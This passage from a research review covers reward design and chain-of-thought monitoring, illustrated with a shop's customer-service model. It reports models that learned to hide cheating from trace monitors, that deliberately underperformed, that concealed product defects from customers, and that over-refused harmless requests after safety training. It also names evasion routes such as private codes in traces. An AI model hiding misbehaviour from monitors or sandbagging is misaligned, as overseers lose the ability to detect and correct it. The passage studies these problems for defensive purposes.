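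Plan-following rewards are lopsided in the same way, because they give a reply credit for carrying out the plan but don't penalize anything else it contains. MOCC-R1's reward partly compensates by comparing the reply with a real counsellor's, but in ordinary customer service there may be no such reference reply.

### Defences with some evidence behind them

Fixing the verifier before training has the clearest support, since the renaming verifier removed the incentive to write lists. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends feeding a verifier many unusual inputs before training and inspecting the cases that a permissive version accepts and a stricter one rejects. The shop could do this with bad replies, such as one that copies out the plan or one that praises itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics, repairing their defects before reinforcement learning starts.

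Gating, which makes the reward for a trace depend on a second condition, has narrower support. In TraceLift, a rubric score for the trace improved accuracy on code only when the reward multiplied it by the measured benefit to the executor. But that benefit was measured with unit tests. If the condition is instead a judge's opinion of the reply, as in R2-Write, a model that fools the judge also meets the condition. A stricter gate isn't always better either. In the image experiments, giving inconsistent outputs no reward worked worse than giving them half.

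A judge not used in training can reveal when the training judge has stopped being informative. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the gap between their scores. A steady gap of, say, 0.1 means only that the outside judge is harsher, but a gap that grows from 0.1 to 0.3 means the model is learning to exploit the training judge. To counter this, the paper randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing.

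Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team then computes how probable it finds those same answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{avg}\big[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)\big],$$

where $x$ is the question, $C$ the rubric, $o$ an answer written with the rubric in view, and each log-probability is an average per token. As the model absorbs the rubric, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. It followed the panel's score closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak judge it peaked or levelled off partway through training, when the training reward was still going up. That makes it a cheap signal for when to stop. It can't detect a bad rubric, however, because a model that has absorbed a bad rubric perfectly also has a $\Delta$ near zero.

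To detect a drop in overall quality, someone has to compare replies without the rubric. On medical questions, a stronger training judge reduced the drop from 2.26 points to 0.95, but only the rubric-free comparison showed that quality was falling. The shop could show its staff the old and new models' replies to the cot message side by side, without the plans or model names, and ask which one they would send.

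## The dispute over grading a model's written reasoning

Plan-following and grounding checks reward a model partly for its reasoning trace. Some AI developers try not to grade the trace because they read it for signs of misbehaviour and fear that grading would make it less informative.

### Reading traces for misbehaviour

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the case for this restraint in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. (Chain of thought is another name for the reasoning trace.) They want developers to use monitors, automated systems that read a model's traces and flag suspicious ones for blocking or review. A model's monitorability is how well its traces reveal misbehaviour to a monitor. When a model exploits a flaw in its reward, the trace often makes this explicit, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

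On hard tasks, a model has to write down some of its reasoning, because the usual architecture can only carry out a long series of dependent steps by writing intermediate results and reading them back. On easier tasks, it may write down its reasoning out of habit, which training can change. A monitor that reads a customer service model's reasoning would rely mostly on this habit, since the replies take little reasoning.

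An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so a trace can contain an intention that would lose marks if it appeared in the answer. If the reward also penalises bad intentions in the trace, a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by leaving those intentions out of the trace, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised models when a monitor detected misbehaviour in the trace. The models learned to stop showing signs of misbehaviour there, but some of the misbehaviour continued.

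*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in a small model. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs that passed the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its traces. At the checkpoint they selected, 86.3% of its programs cheated, passing the visible tests but failing hidden ones. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating programs and 2.9% of the others, so a flagged program was less likely to be cheating than an unflagged one. The team chose this checkpoint because it concealed its cheating, so the figures don't show how bad the problem usually is.

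Milder pressure had a smaller effect when Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter traces. A model judge's rating of its monitorability on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The rating combines two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025): legibility, which is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the same output. A dishonest trace could score well on both if it were clear and complete, and Emmons and colleagues say their measures don't replace tests on models that try to evade a monitor.

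Traces can also become less honest when no reward is applied to them. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels fine-tuned a customer-support model on documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then on documents describing a monitor and the threat of shutdown. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of its replies about faulty products, and a monitor detected only 39.5% of the denials.

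### Astra and the accidental grading of traces

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". That September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported a decline in monitorability. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

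OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. But Astra's system card reports significantly lower monitorability than Sol's at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

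Astra isn't good evidence about grading traces, because the overview doesn't give a cause and at least one other is possible. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. That may not be the explanation either, since the experts Fortune spoke to worried mainly about the precedent for later models.

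Accidents provide more direct evidence. In some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the models that graded outputs could also see the traces. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this had not damaged monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with that analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic, one of which exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's traces to the reward.

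However, a trace shown to a grader by accident may barely affect the score. R2-Write gives its score for the trace three times the weight of its score for the answer, so the accidental cases provide little evidence about how safe that weighting would be.

### SAVeR² and rewards for safe reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, grade traces on purpose. Their concern is that a model can refuse a dangerous request in its answer after setting out the dangerous details in its trace. They first fine-tune the model on 100 traces from a stronger model, then use GRPO with a reward that has four parts, each worth up to 1:

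$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{harmless}} + R_{\text{consistent}} + R_{\text{useful}}.$$

GPT-4o grades every part. The reasoning reward gives half a point for identifying the risks in the request and half for keeping harmful content out of the trace. The consistency reward is stricter than the plan-following checks in earlier sections, because it also penalises an answer for adding anything the trace didn't contain:

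| Test | Fully | Mostly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's logic follows from the trace | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The answer adds no new facts or reasons | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answer refuses or helps, as the trace decided | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The next table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The first two columns come from *Beyond Safe Answers*, a benchmark that scores the answer and the reasoning separately. The last column shows how often attempts to trick the model failed.

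| Training | Safe answers | Safe reasoning | Tricks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 24.6% | 53.2% |
| GRPO with one safety score | 98.8% | 27.3% | 99.2% |
| SAVeR² | 98.9% | 77.9% | 98.4% |

Training with a single safety score made the answers safe but barely changed the reasoning. SAVeR² improved both without lowering accuracy on MATH-500. On the full 671-billion-parameter R1, it raised the score for safe reasoning from 38.0% to 73.0%. Removing the reward for consistency between trace and answer from the smaller model's training lowered its combined benchmark score from 78.0 to 47.9. Human graders agreed with GPT-4o's consistency grades on the same outputs 91% of the time.

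The training also made the model refuse too much. It turned down 47.7% of harmless requests that looked risky, compared with 4.7% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.3%.

Sun and colleagues don't test whether the traces still reflect how the model reaches its answers. Their benchmark checks whether a trace identifies the risks, which is also what the training rewarded. GPT-4o's instructions require the answer to be the "sole product" of the trace, but no judge can establish that by reading the two texts. The results of Ri and colleagues suggest that the model may have settled on a refusal before it wrote the risk analysis.

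Half of the reasoning reward also penalises harmful content in the trace, much as the OpenAI study did. This may be acceptable for refusals, because any harm is visible in the answer itself. It is riskier for a model that acts on its own, whose trace may contain the only sign of sabotage. A good test would give the model an incentive to misbehave and compare how often a monitor catches it before and after this training. OpenAI has released data and code for monitorability tests that could serve as a starting point.

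### Which checks reward concealment

The objection applies to some functional checks much more than others. Suppose the shop's model tells the customer that her cot will arrive by the weekend, which it has no reason to believe. The table shows how three rewards would treat three traces that might come before this reply:

| Trace | Penalty for bad motives | Plan-following check | Grounding check |
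|---|---|---|---|
| A replacement would hurt this month's figures, so I'll say the cot will arrive by the weekend. | loses marks | full marks | loses marks |
| She is worried about her due date, so I'll reassure her about delivery. | full marks | full marks | full marks |
| I'll offer her an express replacement. | full marks | loses marks | full marks |

A supervisor needs to see the first trace. A plan-following check gives it full marks, so the model gains nothing by switching to the innocent version in the second row. The check also penalises the third trace, which would mislead readers. A grounding check penalises the first trace because the customer wrote nothing about the shop's figures. This check therefore pushes the model towards concealment almost as a direct penalty would, although it is meant to stop the model inventing facts.

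Most of the systems in earlier sections combine the two kinds of check. MOCC-R1 takes the lower of its grades for grounding and plan execution, so a candid but ungrounded motive would lower the score even if the reply followed from it. A plan-following judge might also give a lower grade when the plan is distasteful, although it is instructed to check only whether the reply carries out the plan. The shop could test for this by giving its judge pairs like the one in the first row.

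There is little direct evidence on how functional rewards affect honesty. The closest is the hint test by Yu and colleagues. Some rewards for using the trace made models less open about misleading hints and another made them more open, so the effect seems to depend on the reward.

### Rewarding the link without a judge

Anwar and colleagues reward the link between trace and output without having a judge read either. For each prompt, the model samples $n$ traces, each with its own output. Write $p_{ik}$ for the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after trace $k$. The reward measures how much better a trace predicts its own output than the group's traces do on average:

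$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{n\,p_{ii}}{p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in}},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. Suppose one of four traces for the cot message plans to let the customer collect a cot from a nearby branch, and this makes the resulting reply 100 times more probable than the other three traces do. The logarithm is then about 1.36, close to its maximum of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If all four traces contain the same plan and predict the reply equally well, the reward is zero, however honest they are. The method therefore suits tasks on which the model's outputs vary.

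A model could earn this reward by using a private code, in which a harmless phrase in the trace signals what the output will be. To discourage this, a second term penalises changes in how the model turns a given trace into an output. This makes it hard for a phrase originally unrelated to collecting a cot to become a signal for it. The reward affects only the tokens in the trace, while the penalty affects only those in the output.

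The team applied this to the model that had learned to hide its cheating. The training included no reward for correct programs and no feedback from a monitor.

| Model | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Plus link reward | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Plus link reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

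The full method reduced the model's cheating and made the rest easier to spot, though the monitor still missed most of what remained. In the customer-support model, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials. The method also helped with models that nobody had damaged first. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting from part of a trace whether the reply would be unsafe.

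This is the best evidence that a reward on the trace can make it more informative to a monitor. It doesn't justify the judge-based checks in R2-Write or MOCC-R1, because the method uses no judge and deliberately limits changes in what a trace means. The largest gains came from models with planted faults, and Anwar and colleagues did not test whether those gains would survive further training. The traces roughly doubled in length on a set of ethical questions, so a developer who also rewards short traces might undo some of the benefit.

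### A public plan and private reasoning

The shop could try to satisfy both sides by having its model write two texts before the reply. The first is private reasoning, which no grader sees. The second is a short plan with reasons, written for supervisors. A judge compares the plan with the customer's message and the reply, while a monitor reads the private reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Hiding the private reasoning from the judge doesn't fully protect it from the judge's score, because GRPO normally applies the same advantage to the whole sample, including the private reasoning. If private remarks about the shop's figures tend to lead to public plans that mention the figures, and the grounding check penalises those plans, training will make the private remarks less likely too. The shop could prevent this by applying the judge's score only to the tokens of the plan and the reply, much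 as Anwar and colleagues apply their two terms to different parts of the output.

Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model's answers to look good may also affect its reasoning trace, because largely the same weights produce both. Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues found evidence of this in 2026. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary of that result, supervising only a model's outputs can lead it to obscure its reasoning, and it can do the same on tasks it has not seen in training. A public plan is also an output, so grading it could have the same effect.

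Grading the reply already creates some of this pressure, and nobody has measured how much more a plan-following check would add. It may add little, since it doesn't penalise a candid plan. A grounding check on the public plan is more worrying. Using separate weights for the private reasoning and the public plan should reduce how much the pressure spreads between them, and DecomposeR already trains its planner and writer with different added weights.

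Private reasoning that nobody grades may also become useless, like the trace that shrank to a placeholder under an outcome reward in the Stanford experiments. The public plan may become a respectable account that has little to do with the private reasoning. The shop could check for this mismatch by comparing the two texts on a sample of messages, but using the results in the reward would mean grading the private reasoning, so it would have to keep them out.

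Korbak and colleagues accept that grading the reasoning process might help supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, and that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour. That trade is easier to justify for a model that only drafts replies for staff to approve than for one that can issue refunds or change the shop's software on its own.
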